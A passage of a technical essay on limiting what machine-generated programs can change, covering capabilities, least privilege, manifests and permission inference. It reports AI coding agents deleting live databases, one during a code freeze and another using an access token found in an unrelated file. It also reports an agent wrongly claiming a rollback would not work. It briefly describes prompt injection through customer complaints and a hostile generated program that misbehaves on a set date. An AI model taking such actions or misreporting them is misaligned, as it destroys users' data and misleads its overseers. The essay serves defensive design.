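# Manifests and separated privileges: limiting what machine-generated programs can change in a distributed system

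## What a generated program can change, and what it means to limit it

A generated program is one written by a machine, today usually a large language model, and run with little or no line-by-line human review. Much of what any program does stays in its own memory and disappears when it stops. An effect is a change the program makes outside that memory, such as writing a file, sending a message or ordering a payment. Effects outlast the program, and in a distributed system, where several computers work together over a network, they often occur on machines that belong to someone else.

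Limiting a generated program means deciding in advance which effects it can have, and building its environment so that every other attempt fails, whether or not anyone trusts the code. The line between what the program may and may not change is its control boundary. Researchers developed most of the methods before language models existed, for the time-sharing computers of the 1960s and 1970s, which ran strangers' programs side by side. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* collected the principles that engineers still cite. Its glossary defines confinement as letting a "borrowed program" use data while ensuring that it cannot release them. A program from a language model is borrowed in much the same sense, because the person who runs it did not write it and may never read it.

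Take an online shop whose owner asks a language model for a program to handle refunds. The program reads complaints and order records, and it asks a payment company to return money to customers. The operator, meaning whoever runs the program and answers for it, wants it to serve this one merchant, to refund at most €50 per order and 40 orders a day, and to touch nothing else. Write r(o) for everything the program has ever refunded on order o, and D for the set of orders on which it pays out on a given day. Every order in D must then belong to the merchant, and

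r(o) ≤ €50 for each o in D, and |D| ≤ 40.

Together these conditions cap a day's payments at 40 × €50 = €2,000. The quantity r(o) has to be a running total, because a limit on each payment alone would allow ten €50 refunds on the same order.

### Authority and how programs come by it

The refund program has no right to write to the payment company's ledger, but it can still change the ledger because the company's software writes there at its request. In *The Structure of Authority*, Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro (2005) call a direct access right a "permission" and use "authority" for everything a program can bring about, including what other programs do on its behalf. An operator who lists only a program's permissions will underestimate what it can do.

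Most programs get far more authority than they need. The same paper gives the example of Solitaire, which has to draw in its window, receive the player's clicks and write one score file. On an ordinary desktop it runs with all of the user's authority, so a corrupted copy could delete any of the user's files or search the user's email for something to sell. This is ambient authority, which a program has merely because of the account or machine it runs on. Miller, Yee and Shapiro, in *Capability Myths Demolished*, define it as authority that its user exercises without selecting it. Their example is the Unix function `open()`. The caller supplies a file name but no credential, and the call succeeds or fails depending on the account the caller runs under. The refund program would have ambient authority if it ran on the shop's main server with access to the shop's full payment key, and it could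 then refund any order for any amount.

The alternative is to give a program what it needs for the task as capabilities, which are unforgeable references that each name a resource and carry the right to use it in stated ways. Two Unix commands for copying a file show the difference. With `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, the shell passes two strings to `cp`, which opens the files itself and so needs authority over every file the user might name. With `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the shell opens both files and passes the open connections to `cat`, which needs only the right to read one file and write the other. Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro point out that on today's systems both commands run with the user's whole authority. An operator could remove the excess authority from `cat` without breaking anything, but not from `cp`.

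Under least privilege, the best-known of the 1975 principles, every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder describe an airline where a reservation agent can book and cancel seats for people whose names he can supply, while only the boarding agent can also print the passenger list. If the police ask for the list, the reservation desk cannot give it out, so the request goes to the right level of management. The principle limits the damage from a mistake and reduces the number of programs to audit afterward. It leaves open whether "privilege" means permission or authority, and Miller and colleagues argue that only authority measures the real exposure.

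Under a companion principle, fail-safe defaults, the operator lists what is permitted and refuses the rest. This makes omissions easier to notice. If the operator of the refund program forgets to permit access to the order records, the program fails on its first day and somebody complains. An operator who lists prohibitions instead, and forgets bank transfers, sees no sign of the mistake until the program has transferred money it shouldn't have.

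### The guard and what it rests on

Saltzer and Schroeder picture protection as a wall around each object, with one door and a guard who checks everyone who enters. Engineers call this guard a reference monitor. It must check every access, and the programs it controls must be unable to bypass or alter it. It should also be small enough for people to verify.

The simplest case in the 1975 paper is a piece of hardware that keeps programs out of one another's memory. A register in the processor holds two numbers, a base b and a bound n. Whenever the running program refers to a memory address a, the hardware lets the reference through only if

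b ≤ a < b + n.

With b = 4,000 and n = 1,000, a program can use addresses 4,000 to 4,999, and a reference to 5,200 fails. The limit would fail if the program could load new numbers into the register, so the processor also keeps a bit that marks the privileged state and accepts new numbers only while that bit is on. One program, the supervisor, runs with the bit on. Any other program can turn it on only through an instruction that also hands control to the supervisor, at an entry point the supervisor's designers chose.

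The trusted base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the limits to hold. Here it consists of the comparing circuit, the register, the bit and the supervisor. If the supervisor loads the wrong base, the circuit enforces the wrong limit. Saltzer and Schroeder want protection mechanisms to be small and simple because an error that opens an unwanted path doesn't show up in normal use, which never tries that path, and can be found only by close inspection. The refund program has a larger trusted base, which includes the operating system, the payment company's software, whatever component counts the refunds, and the file in which the operator typed 50 rather than 500.

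### Separating concerns and separating privileges

Programmers have long divided software into parts for reasons unrelated to security. In *On the role of scientific thought*, Dijkstra (1974) described "the separation of concerns" as the habit of studying one aspect of a subject in isolation, such as a program's correctness or its efficiency, while knowing that it is only one of several. He recommended it for the "effective ordering of one's thoughts" and did not discuss access rights. In software, the habit became a rule for organising code. In the refund program, for example, one module decides whether a customer should get money back, and another communicates with the payment company.

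Privilege separation divides a program so that only a small part holds the dangerous rights. As long as the two modules run in one process, they share its memory and the payment key, so a fault in either can spend money, however cleanly the code is divided. To separate their privileges, the operator has to put them in separate processes and give the key only to the sending part. The deciding part can then only request payments. This split is possible because the modules already interact only by passing an order number and an amount from one to the other. It would not be possible if the program mixed its refund rules with its payment calls throughout.

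Miller and colleagues build on this connection. Good modular design already leaves each part knowing about few others, and parts with no way to reach each other cannot harm each other, so access rights can follow the divisions that programmers draw anyway. They object to the common practice of designing a system and allocating access rights afterwards, as a separate job: "One cannot make a system more modular by adding a modularity module." (The 1975 principle with the confusingly similar name, separation of privilege, is something else. It requires two keys for one lock, as on a safe-deposit box.)

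### Reading the code

This machinery would be less pressing if people could read a program and see what it will do. Language models have made that much harder because they write code so quickly. In May 2026 Jarred Sumner, who works at Anthropic, had the company's model Claude translate Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner created Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript outside the browser. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that the original had 535,496 lines and that about 64 copies of Claude worked at a time, producing up to 1,300 lines a minute. Sumner merged the result after 11 days, adding 1,009,272 lines. A person reading one line every second, day and night, would need 11.7 days to read them.

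Two further copies of Claude also reviewed every line, with instructions to assume that it was wrong. Sumner checked that they were catching real discrepancies and read a good deal of the code himself alongside the original. Bun's whole test suite passed, with more than a million checks on some platforms. The port still introduced 19 known regressions, all since fixed. One came from replacing Zig's `assert` with Rust's `debug_assert!`. Zig's `assert` is an ordinary function, so the code inside its brackets runs in every version of the program, whereas Rust removes `debug_assert!` and its contents from the release version. The two lines look almost the same, and the debug version worked, but the release version skipped a step that registered a file for automatic reloading.

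Nineteen regressions in a million lines is a good record, but the port had an original to compare against and a large set of tests that did not depend on the language of the code. Most generated programs have neither. The regressions were also accidental, and a writer who wanted to conceal an effect could deliberately choose the same kind of spot. The code spread quickly. By July, Willison (2026) had found the Rust version inside the copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, on his own computer, and concluded that it was running on millions of devices.

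Sumner's account also shows the difference between asking for a limit and enforcing it. Early on, the copies of Claude were undoing one another's work in a shared repository by running commands that set aside or discard unsaved changes. He added an instruction not to use those commands, and work resumed. But some of Bun's tests use up all of a machine's network connections or write gigabytes to disk, and for these he wanted "stronger isolation than 'please'". He used a Linux feature to cap memory and processor time. The machine still ran out of disk space, which those caps did not cover, and crashed several times.

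### The deletion at Replit

An instruction failed with worse consequences in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was trying out the coding agent of Replit, a platform for building and hosting applications. (An agent is a language model that issues commands as well as text.) According to Fortune (2025), which drew on Lemkin's posts, the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a "code and action freeze" that should have ruled out any change to live systems. When Lemkin asked about restoring the data, the agent replied that a rollback would not work, but he tried it and got the data back. The agent also generated an apology and an explanation that it had panicked. That explanation is poor evidence about the cause, because the agent had just been wrong about the rollback.

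The freeze, whatever form it took, did not remove the agent's right to delete data, since the deletion went through. In response, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote in a post reproduced by NDTV that the company was separating development databases from live ones "to prevent this categorically". *Development and production databases*, part of Replit's current documentation, says that development and live data were previously kept in one database. The agent now works on a development database and can only read the live one, through a read-only copy.

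The agent has less authority over the live database than before, but it can still change it indirectly. If the agent deletes a column from the development database, the column is also deleted from the live one when the user next publishes the application. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval, so this safeguard depends on the user noticing the warning.

### What distribution adds

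Replit controlled both the agent and its access to the database, so it could change what the agent was able to reach. No single company had that control in April 2026, when an agent deleted the database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. The database ran on the servers of Railway, a hosting company. The agent was working on a routine task when it had a problem with a credential. According to PocketOS's founder, whose account The Daily WTF reprints, it found an access token "in a file completely unrelated to the task". It then sent Railway a single request to delete the storage volume that held the live data.

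The founder says the token was created to add and remove web domains. Railway offers tokens that cover a single project, but this one covered everything in the account. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes for Railway that its servers treated the request exactly as they would one from a customer's automated build scripts. The servers ran the deletion immediately, and Railway later recovered the data.

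A token of this kind is only a string of characters, so any program that can read the file containing it can use it from any machine. Nothing in the request shows who made the token or for what purpose. Capability-based operating systems avoid this by keeping capabilities separate from ordinary data, so that a program cannot obtain one by reading a file, but no such system spans the internet.

No single kernel, the core of an operating system and the usual place for checks, handles every action. The customer's machine handled an ordinary file read and an ordinary outgoing encrypted connection. Railway's servers received a valid token and a well-formed request. Nothing on either side showed that a token for web domains was being used to delete a database in the middle of an unrelated task. Lampson, a computer scientist at Microsoft, wrote that where nobody manages the whole system, security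 needs "a clear story about who is trusted for each step".

The parts of a distributed system also fail separately, which makes even a simple limit hard to apply. If the refund program sends the payment company a request to return €50 and the connection drops before the answer arrives, the program can't determine whether the request was lost or the money was sent. If it tries again, the customer may receive €100. A limit of 40 refunds a day is also hard to apply if the shop runs the program on two servers and each keeps its own count. Together they can refund 80 orders, totaling €4,000, in a day without either count exceeding 40.

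### What the limits have to withstand

A threat model specifies the failures and attacks a defence must withstand. The refund program may contain a mistake, such as confusing cents with euros and ordering €4,500 where €45 was due. The deletions at Replit and Railway also count as mistakes, since no account of either mentions an attacker.

Injected text may also steer a generated program. A customer can write a complaint that includes a sentence aimed at a language model, such as a claim that the shop has approved refunds on all of this customer's orders. If the program passes complaints to a model for a decision, the model may act on that sentence as though it came from the shop. Miller, Yee and Shapiro discuss an older form of the problem, the confused deputy, which is a program that holds authority from one party and misuses it at the prompting of another. In the classic story, a compiler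 has the right to write to a billing file. A user names that file as the place for the compiler's output, and the compiler overwrites the bills without exceeding its access rights.

The generator may also be hostile. Someone may have tampered with the model, or the model may produce harmful code on its own. The program might then pass every test and start misdirecting refunds on a certain date. This is the hardest case, because such a program can search for gaps that an accident would rarely hit. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder observed that many unprotected systems had features to prevent mistakes, but they declined to call these security, even when the features were good enough that any breach was probably deliberate.

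The operator usually cannot tell which kind of program has arrived, so the limits have to hold against a hostile one. They do so only if the trusted base is sound and the operator has specified the right limits. Even then, the program can still do anything the grant permits. A hostile refund program can obey every rule and still pay €50 a day to each of forty accomplices, if each places a new order with the shop.

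## What a manifest declares and how it becomes a grant

To enforce limits on a generated program, an operator needs them written in a form that a computer can check. A manifest is a machine-readable declaration, attached to a program, of the resources and actions requested for the program. Whoever produced the program usually writes the manifest, so the same language model may write both. The operator narrows the request, and the program receives what remains, which is called the grant. A careless or dishonest author can request too much in a manifest but cannot grant it.

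### The fields

Manifest formats differ, but most declare similar things. *AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives one of the fullest lists, for an operating system designed to run AI agents.

The identity field gives the program's name, its version and a hash of its code. A hash is a fixed-length number calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters even one character. Including the hash ties the manifest to one exact program. If the refund program's manifest gave only a name, anyone who could replace the file could run their own code with the operator's approval. The identity field in AgenticOS can also record the version of the model behind an agent, since the same code can behave differently with a different model.

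Readable inputs and writable outputs are separate fields because a program can leak what it reads and damage what it writes. Some formats allow quite exact limits. In Google's Fuchsia operating system, every unit of software has a manifest. *Component manifest (.cml) reference* gives the rules for the format. A directory entry can set the maximum rights, such as read-only, and limit access to one subdirectory.

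A domain name alone does little to limit a program's network access, because one server may offer many functions. Zhao and colleagues tie each network permission to a domain, the start of a path, an HTTP method, a type of data and a budget. (In HTTP, the protocol of the web, the GET method normally fetches information and the POST method normally submits it.) An operator can then let the refund program look up past refunds on the payment company's server without letting it create new payments there.

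Another field lists the services the program calls. A service acts with its own rights, as the payment company's software does when it changes the ledger for the refund program. Each entry should therefore also limit what the program may request from the service, such as whose orders it may refund and for how much.

Resource budgets cap memory, processor time, disk space, network requests or the use of language models. The rule that whatever the manifest omits is forbidden is easy to break here, because people tend to read a missing budget as "no limit", even though they read a missing network entry as "no access". Sumner's caps had such a gap for disk space. A safe format treats a missing budget as zero or uses a default the operator has chosen.

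Finally, the manifest lists the actions that a person must confirm before they run. Zhao and colleagues give sending e-mail, committing code, deploying services and transferring money as examples. Their design also logs who confirmed the action, what the confirmation covered and which version of the policy applied.

### From request to grant

Let M be everything the manifest requests, P everything the operator's policy allows, and L everything the launcher could do, where the launcher is the person or program that starts the new program. The grant is

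G = M ∩ P ∩ L,

where ∩ means that an action has to belong to all three sets. The system refuses everything else, including an action that the operator and the launcher would both have allowed but the manifest does not list.

Leaving out any of the three creates a different security problem. Without M, every program would start with all the rights its launcher can pass on, which is ambient authority again. Without P, the program's author would decide its limits. Without L, a launcher could gain rights by starting a program, so an employee who cannot read the payroll could list it in a program's manifest and run the program to read it.

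Lists of files and addresses intersect to give only the entries that every list includes. A cap stands for the set of totals it allows, so a €100 cap and a €50 cap intersect to give a €50 cap. A confirmation rule stands for the set of actions that may go ahead without a person's confirmation, so if any party requires confirmation for an action, the grant requires it too.

Chrome applies a version of this rule to extensions, the add-on programs that read or change web pages. Chromium's *Extension Permissions*, which documents the browser's code, gives an example. An extension requests `*://google.com/maps`, which covers the maps pages over encrypted or unencrypted connections. The user approves `https://*.google.com/*`, which covers everything on google.com and its subdomains, but only over encrypted connections. Chrome grants only the overlap, `https://google.com/maps`, because the request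 includes unencrypted pages the user never approved, and the approval covers more than the extension needs. The user is both operator and launcher here, so P and L come from the same person.

Fuchsia builds the launcher's limit into its structure. Its units of software, called components, form a tree. A component lists what it needs under `use`, and its parent lists what it passes down under `offer`. A component receives a capability only if there is a valid route through every component between it and the capability's source. A parent therefore cannot pass on a directory it never receives. It can also attenuate a directory it does receive, which means passing it on with fewer rights than it holds. According to Fuchsia's documentation, a component can interact with the rest of the system only through the capabilities in its own namespace and a few numbered handles it receives, so it cannot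 reach anything that no manifest routes to it.

A program's author usually doesn't know the details of the machine it will run on. In many systems, the manifest therefore declares a general need, such as "write files to a log directory", and the operator or the system later binds it to a particular directory or other resource. A Fuchsia component can request a directory called `config`, and its parent decides which directory that name refers to. A Chrome extension can declare optional access to any website, and the user then grants access to individual sites as needed. With the `activeTab` permission, the extension gets access to a single browser tab and loses it when the user closes the tab or moves to another site.

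In the two-stage form, a general declaration such as "any website" may limit almost nothing. The binding sets the real limit, so something other than the program must choose it, as the shell does for `cat`.

### Singularity

Microsoft's research division began an operating system called Singularity in 2003. No code could run on it without a manifest, and a user started a program by invoking its manifest rather than an executable file (Hunt and Larus, 2007, *Singularity*). By default, a new process could only change its own memory and start or stop child processes. To open a file, it needed a capability in the form of one end of a communication channel to the file system. When the process started, the system gave it the channel ends specified in its manifest, and other processes could send it more later.

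Device drivers, the programs that operate hardware, were a hard test for manifests. Windows, Linux and FreeBSD loaded drivers into the kernel, where each driver could reach all the hardware in the machine. Spear, Roeder and colleagues (2006), in *Solving the Starting Problem*, cite an estimate that drivers caused 85% of diagnosed Windows crashes. They gave each Singularity driver a manifest that listed every hardware resource and communication channel the driver would use.

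Their driver for an S3 Trio video card, for example, declares 32 input/output ports starting at number 960, two smaller groups of ports, two memory areas at fixed addresses and one 4-megabyte memory area whose address the machine assigns. Before installing a driver, Singularity checks that a matching device exists and that no other driver has claimed the same fixed resources. A range of n₁ ports starting at b₁ overlaps a range of n₂ ports starting at b₂ exactly when

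b₁ < b₂ + n₂ and b₂ < b₁ + n₁.

If another driver claimed 16 ports starting at 984, both conditions would hold, since 960 < 1,000 and 984 < 992. The installer would find the conflict without running either driver. It allows an overlap only if both manifests declare that the drivers are meant to share the resource.

The 4-megabyte area is an example of the two-stage form. The manifest gives its size, and at start-up the bus that connects the card to the computer reports its location. The kernel checks that the area is large enough and passes it to the driver. If the bus reports a larger area than the driver expects, the kernel can trim the excess. The operator's policy is in a separate file, which can, for instance, allow no more than two network cards to have public names on the system.

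A driver couldn't use hardware it hadn't declared, because it could reach hardware only through special objects, which only trusted system code could create. The compiler generated the code that fetched these objects, using the same declarations that went into the manifest, so if a programmer left something out, the driver couldn't use it. Spear and colleagues regard this dependence as a key feature because it gives programmers a reason to keep manifests accurate. Checking the driver's hardware accesses added less than 0.6% overhead in a test that read 512 megabytes from a disk. Some devices can write directly to the computer's memory, and the design didn't stop a faulty or fraudulent driver from telling such a device to overwrite another program's memory. Spear and colleagues expected future hardware to prevent this.

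Singularity also fixed a program's code when it started. On most systems, a running process can load plug-ins or generate new instructions, and checking the original file then gives little information about what is running. *Sealing OS Processes to Improve Dependability and Security* (Hunt, Aiken and colleagues, 2006) proposed "sealed" processes with four guarantees. Nothing can alter a process's code after it starts, and no process can directly access another's data. Processes communicate only through explicit channels, where the receiver knows the sender and can refuse. The system's own functions cannot be used to bypass these rules.

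A sealed process that needs new code has to start it as a separate process, and on Singularity that process has its own manifest. This matters for AI agents because they often write a short script and run it immediately. In an ordinary process, the script would have all the agent's rights. The main drawback of sealing is that it rules out just-in-time compilation, in which a program translates parts of itself into machine instructions while it runs.

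Hunt and Larus measured the cost of basic operations on a 1.8 GHz AMD processor. The figures are in processor cycles.

| Operation | Singularity | Linux | FreeBSD | Windows |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Creating a process | 388,000 | 719,000 | 1,030,000 | 5,380,000 |
| Message and reply | 1,040 | 5,800 | 13,300 | 6,340 |
| Switch between threads | 365 | 906 | 911 | 753 |
| Call to the kernel | 80 | 437 | 878 | 627 |

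At that speed, creating a process took about 0.22 milliseconds on Singularity and 0.40 on Linux, fast enough on Singularity to give every plug-in its own process. The low overhead came from software isolation, not from the manifests. Singularity kept processes apart mainly by verifying that their code was memory-safe, without the hardware barriers that other systems use. When Hunt and Larus added hardware barriers between the three processes of a file-reading benchmark, it ran 37.7% slower. Relying on software alone also puts the verifier and the compiler in the trusted base, and Hunt and Larus expected their compiler to contain bugs.

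A commentary from Harvard asks why the project didn't keep both kinds of protection, since its goal was dependability, not speed. It also notes that the project mostly measured speed, because dependability is hard to measure in a prototype. The objection is fair, because the table shows that an operating system can require manifests and sealed processes and still be fast, but gives no evidence that such a system fails less often. The commentary describes Singularity's direct impact as limited.

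### Manifests in use and on paper

Singularity remained a research system, but manifests are now common in ordinary products. They differ in what they list and in who narrows the request.

| System | What the manifest lists | Who narrows it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singularity | Code, hardware, communication channels | Installer and system policy | Research prototype |
| Android | Named permissions, such as camera or location | The phone's user | Deployed |
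| Chrome extensions | Browser functions and patterns of web addresses | The browser's user | Deployed |
| Fuchsia | Directories, storage and services, with rights | Parent components | Deployed on smart displays |
| AgenticOS | Inputs, outputs, network, tools, models, confirmations | A policy component between the agent and the system | Design |

Android and Chrome have both moved some permission decisions from installation to the time of use. Since 2015, Android has asked for sensitive permissions while an application runs. Chrome lets extension developers mark permissions and websites as optional, so that the user grants them at run time, and Google recommends this wherever the extension can work without them. Someone who has just clicked a "save this page" button can better judge a request for access to that page than someone installing the extension.

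Fuchsia's manifests are more detailed but mostly invisible to users, because developers write the routes between components. According to 9to5Google's *Fuchsia version 16 rolling out to Nest Hub devices, here’s what’s new* (2024), Google moved all three models of its Nest Hub display from a Linux-based system to Fuchsia over several years. Google was still releasing software for them in 2026.

AgenticOS goes furthest, with what Zhao and colleagues call a manifest-only runtime. Before an agent starts, a builder called Weaver creates the set of functions the agent can call, working from the manifest alone. If the manifest lists no network access, the agent's memory contains no function for opening a connection or looking up an address. An attacker who took over the agent would have no such function to call, whereas on Linux they could still call it and look for a flaw in the permission check.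 The protection would fail if Weaver created the wrong functions. Zhao and colleagues describe AgenticOS as a "conceptual architecture" and report no measurements. They expect its calls to be slower than ordinary system calls, and existing programs would need changes to run on it.

### The refund program's manifest

Suppose the shop sells through a marketplace that keeps every merchant's orders in one database, where the shop is merchant 417. A language model writes the refund program along with this manifest:

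```yaml
identity:
  name: refund-handler
  version: 1.0
  code_sha256: 9f2c...41ab   # 64 digits, shortened
read:
  - complaints/merchant-417/*
  - orders/*
write:
  - refund-log, add entries only
network:
  - GET https://*.payments.example/*
services:
  complaint-classifier:
    calls_per_day: 500
  refund-service:
    merchants: any
    max_total_per_order: 100 EUR
    max_orders_per_day: 100
budgets:
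  memory: 512 MB
  disk: 1 GB
  processor_time: 1 hour per day
confirm:
  - refunds on orders more than 90 days old
```

The classifier is a language model that sorts complaints, and the refund service is a separate program that passes requests to the payment company. The manifest is plausible but too permissive. It covers other merchants' orders, and its refund limits are higher than the owner wants. The owner, who is the operator, has written a policy for programs that handle refunds. A customer service employee starts the program from an account that can read only this shop's data and can refund up to €200 per order.

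| Field | Manifest | Operator's policy | Launcher | Grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints to read | This shop's | This shop's | This shop's | This shop's |
| Orders to read | Every merchant's | Every merchant's | This shop's | This shop's |
| Refund log | Add entries | Any change | Any change | Add entries |
| Network | GET, all of payments.example | GET, api.payments.example/v1/refunds/ | Any address | GET, api.payments.example/v1/refunds/ |
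| Whose orders to refund | Any merchant's | This shop's | This shop's | This shop's |
| Total per order | €100 | €50 | €200 | €50 |
| Orders refunded per day | 100 | 40 | No limit | 40 |
| Classifier calls per day | 500 | 1,000 | No limit | 500 |
| Memory | 512 MB | 1 GB | 8 GB | 512 MB |
| Disk | 1 GB | 200 MB | 50 GB | 200 MB |
| Processor time per day | 1 hour | 2 hours | No limit | 1 hour |
| Sending e-mail | Not listed | Allowed | Allowed | Refused |
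| Person must confirm | Orders over 90 days old | Second refund on an order | Nothing | Both cases |

The manifest would let the program pay out up to 100 × €100 = €10,000 a day, but the policy's lower refund limits reduce this to the €2,000 that the owner intended. The employee's account prevents the program from seeing other merchants' orders. The program cannot send e-mail because its manifest does not list e-mail. The grant applies only to the file with the listed hash.

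### How manifests fail

A manifest can be accurate and still too coarse to limit much. Android's internet permission covers every address on the internet. According to Chromium, Chrome currently ignores the path in the host permissions that control functions such as reading cookies, so an extension that lists google.com/maps gets those functions for all of google.com. If the system also ignored the path and method in the refund program's network entry, the program could send any kind of request to the payment company's server. With a stray access key, like the one the agent found at PocketOS, it could then order payments that bypass the refund service and its limits.

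Precise entries only partly solve the problem, because each one describes a single action. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, an agent fetches data, has a model summarise them, writes the summary to a document and uploads it. The manifest may allow every step while the sequence leaks confidential data. AgenticOS therefore includes rules about which inputs may flow to which outputs. Zhao and colleagues also discuss a program whose manifest describes it as data analysis while its code scans the network for passwords. They accept that no analysis can determine the purpose of arbitrary code, so their design focuses on preventing undeclared purposes from having effects.

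Code can also change after someone has approved it. When a Chrome extension updates, the browser compares the permission warnings for the old and new versions. If there are no new warnings, the extension keeps running, however much its code has changed. An approval can also remain in effect after an extension stops requesting the permission. If an extension drops a permission in version 2 and restores it in version 3, Chrome does not ask anyone who installed version 1 to approve it again.

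Malwarebytes reported in *“Sleeper” browser extensions woke up as spyware on 4 million devices* (2025) that a group of Chrome and Edge extensions on about 4.3 million devices had behaved normally for years before their developers turned them into spyware through silent updates. Google had featured and verified some of them, according to researchers at the security company Koi quoted in Information Age. Chrome would have disabled any extension whose update requested permissions that trigger new warnings until the user agreed, so the attackers presumably worked within permissions that users had already granted.

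A grant tied to a code hash would have stopped the updates, because a changed file has a different hash and needs a new approval. It would not have stopped the extensions from checking a server every hour for new JavaScript and running whatever they received, because a hash of the installed file doesn't cover code that arrives later. Sealed processes have a similar gap, because Hunt and colleagues allow interpreters, which read a program as data and carry out its instructions. The refund program has a milder form of the problem, because its decisions depend on the complaint classifier, whose model can change while the program's hash stays the same. The other limits in the grant still apply in these cases, so the program cannot refund more than €50 on one order, whatever the classifier returns.

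Manifests also depend on somebody reading them, and hashes make this harder. If a model rewrites the refund program every week, the operator has to approve a new hash and manifest each time, and most of the manifests will be nearly identical to the last. Chrome shows its users as few warnings as it can. It shows none for permissions considered harmless, and it merges a warning into a broader one that already covers it. But the user still has to decide with little information. *Chrome Extension Hijacked to Deliver Malware, Steal Crypto Wallets*, a TechRepublic article, describes QuickLens, an extension with about 7,000 users that reportedly changed owners in early February 2026. On 17 February, an update expanded its permissions and connected it to a server from which attackers could control it. If the new permissions triggered new warnings, Chrome would have disabled the extension until each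 user accepted them, and anyone who accepted out of habit let the malware in. Otherwise, the update would have taken effect without users being asked to approve it.

This problem affects the operator's policy less, because the operator can write it once, when no program is waiting for approval. The employee who starts the refund program may approve its manifest, which lists a requested limit of €100 per order, without reading it. Even then, the program can refund only €50 per order, because the shop's owner set that limit in the policy.

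## Working out which permissions a program needs

The refund program's manifest requested every merchant's orders, although the program serves a single shop. If the operator had granted the request, the program would have run normally and nobody would have noticed. Let N be the set of permissions a program needs for its task, and G the set it receives. A permission in G but not in N is excess, and a permission in N but not in G is missing. Two measures from the study of search engines turn these errors into fractions:

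precision = |G ∩ N| / |G| and recall = |G ∩ N| / |N|,

where the bars count the members of a set. Excess permissions lower precision and missing ones lower recall. If a program needs five permissions and receives eight, including four of those five, its precision is 4/8 = 0.5 and its recall is 4/5 = 0.8. Granting everything gives perfect recall and very low precision. The same measures work for a manifest before the operator narrows it.

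Because only missing permissions lead to complaints, operators who respond to nothing else keep adding permissions and have no occasion to remove any.

Nobody can observe N directly, so every method estimates it from something else.

| Method | Tends to add permissions for | Tends to miss permissions for |
|---|---|---|
| Static analysis: a tool examines the code without running it | Code that never runs, and every operation a call might perform | Calls hidden in outside libraries or chosen at run time |
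| Recording: a tool logs what the program does in test runs | Anything harmful or accidental that happens during the recording | Actions that did not occur, or that the log does not cover |
| A language model reads the code | Features the documentation mentions but the code does not use | Details it overlooks in a large program |

### Static analysis, from phones to the cloud

A static analysis tool finds the calls a program makes to the system and looks up the permission each call requires. Felt, Chin and colleagues built such a tool, Stowaway, for Android 2.2 and described it in *Android Permissions Demystified* (2011). They had to make the lookup table themselves because Android's documentation listed permission requirements for only 78 methods, and six of those entries were wrong. They modified Android to log its permission checks, ran generated tests that covered 85% of the system's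 methods, and found 1,259 methods with checks.

Stowaway reported unneeded permissions in 323 of 900 applications, about 36%. The excess was usually small. Of the flagged applications whose code Stowaway could follow completely, 56% had one extra permission and 94% had four or fewer. Felt and colleagues checked a sample of 40 applications by hand and found that 3 of Stowaway's 42 warnings were wrong. In those three cases, the application needed the permission for something the table did not cover, such as running a system command that makes its own permission check. If Stowaway had written the manifests, it would have left these permissions out.

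It would also have included unneeded permissions, because Stowaway counted code that could never run and assumed that any application using one of the phone's databases might both read and write to it. The hardest cases involved reflection, a feature of Java that lets a program choose which method to call while it is running. Of the 900 applications, 61% used reflection, and in 105 of them Stowaway could not work out every call.

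Many of the developers' mistakes came from confusing permission with authority. Of the applications that requested the camera permission without needing it, 81% opened the phone's own camera application, which already has that permission. Other developers had copied bad advice from message boards or forgotten to remove a permission they had used for testing. Felt and colleagues concluded that developers were mostly trying to request the right permissions.

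Developers of cloud software often request far more permissions than their programs need. In *Permissions on the Loose*, Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026) analysed 789 open-source applications for Lambda, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) service that runs short functions on demand. The applications' policies granted 538,390 permissions, but static analysis found that they needed only 1,896 of these, or about 0.35%. The median application had nine permissions and needed one. The analysis found excess permissions in 47.7% of the applications.

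Wildcards account for nearly all of the total. In an AWS policy, `s3:*` allows every action on Amazon's file storage service, and `*` alone allows every action on every service. The 184 applications with a wildcard among their permitted actions averaged 2,878 permissions each and held 98% of all permissions granted. The other 605 averaged about 15, more than four times what they needed. An Android developer had to name each extra permission, whereas a cloud developer can add hundreds with one character. Twelve of the applications had permissions that would let an intruder turn off logging or delete alarms, and none of the twelve needed them.

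Yeboah-Duako and Datta report no count of missing permissions, because they assumed that the developers' policies worked and discarded any permission that their tool inferred but the developer had not granted. They did test whether 31 functions from four applications still ran under the reduced policies. On a local imitation of AWS, 23 functions worked under both the old and new policies. Six failed under both, which they count as "preserved" behaviour, although a function that fails anyway is a poor test of its permissions. Across the imitation and the real AWS, two functions worked only under the old policy. They trace one of these failures to a call through an outside library that their tool missed, and the other to randomness in the application.

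### Recording what a program does

A recorded policy allows what the program did during a trial and refuses the rest. AWS's *Generating a policy based on access activity* explains how to build one from the last seven days of an account's logs. The result contains few excess permissions, since the program used everything on the list, but a week is a short time. If a program performs some action on any given day with probability p, a recording of d days misses the action with probability

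(1 − p)^d.

A seven-day recording has a 79% chance of missing an action that happens on one day in 30, and a 90-day recording has a 5% chance. In the refund program, a refund on a very old order might be that rare.

The log can also have gaps. According to AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer policy generation*, the generated policies do not identify individual actions on stored data, such as reading a file from Amazon's storage service. They also omit `iam:PassRole`, which lets a program hand a set of access rights to another service, because the log does not track it. Someone has to add these permissions by hand.

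An unused permission may still be needed. A backup program may not use its right to restore files for years, so anyone relying on a recording of its activity would classify that right as excess, although the code plainly calls for it. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, reported in 2022 that 99% of more than 680,000 cloud identities had permissions they did not use. Yeboah-Duako and Datta found a lower figure, 47.7%, but the two studies covered different populations and counted different things.

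Recording what a generated program does in a trial run can add harmful behavior to its policy. If the program sends customer data to a stranger during the trial, the policy will list the stranger's address as one the program needs. The policy does block the connection if the program first attempts it after the trial, because the address isn't listed.

### AgentBound: having a model read the code

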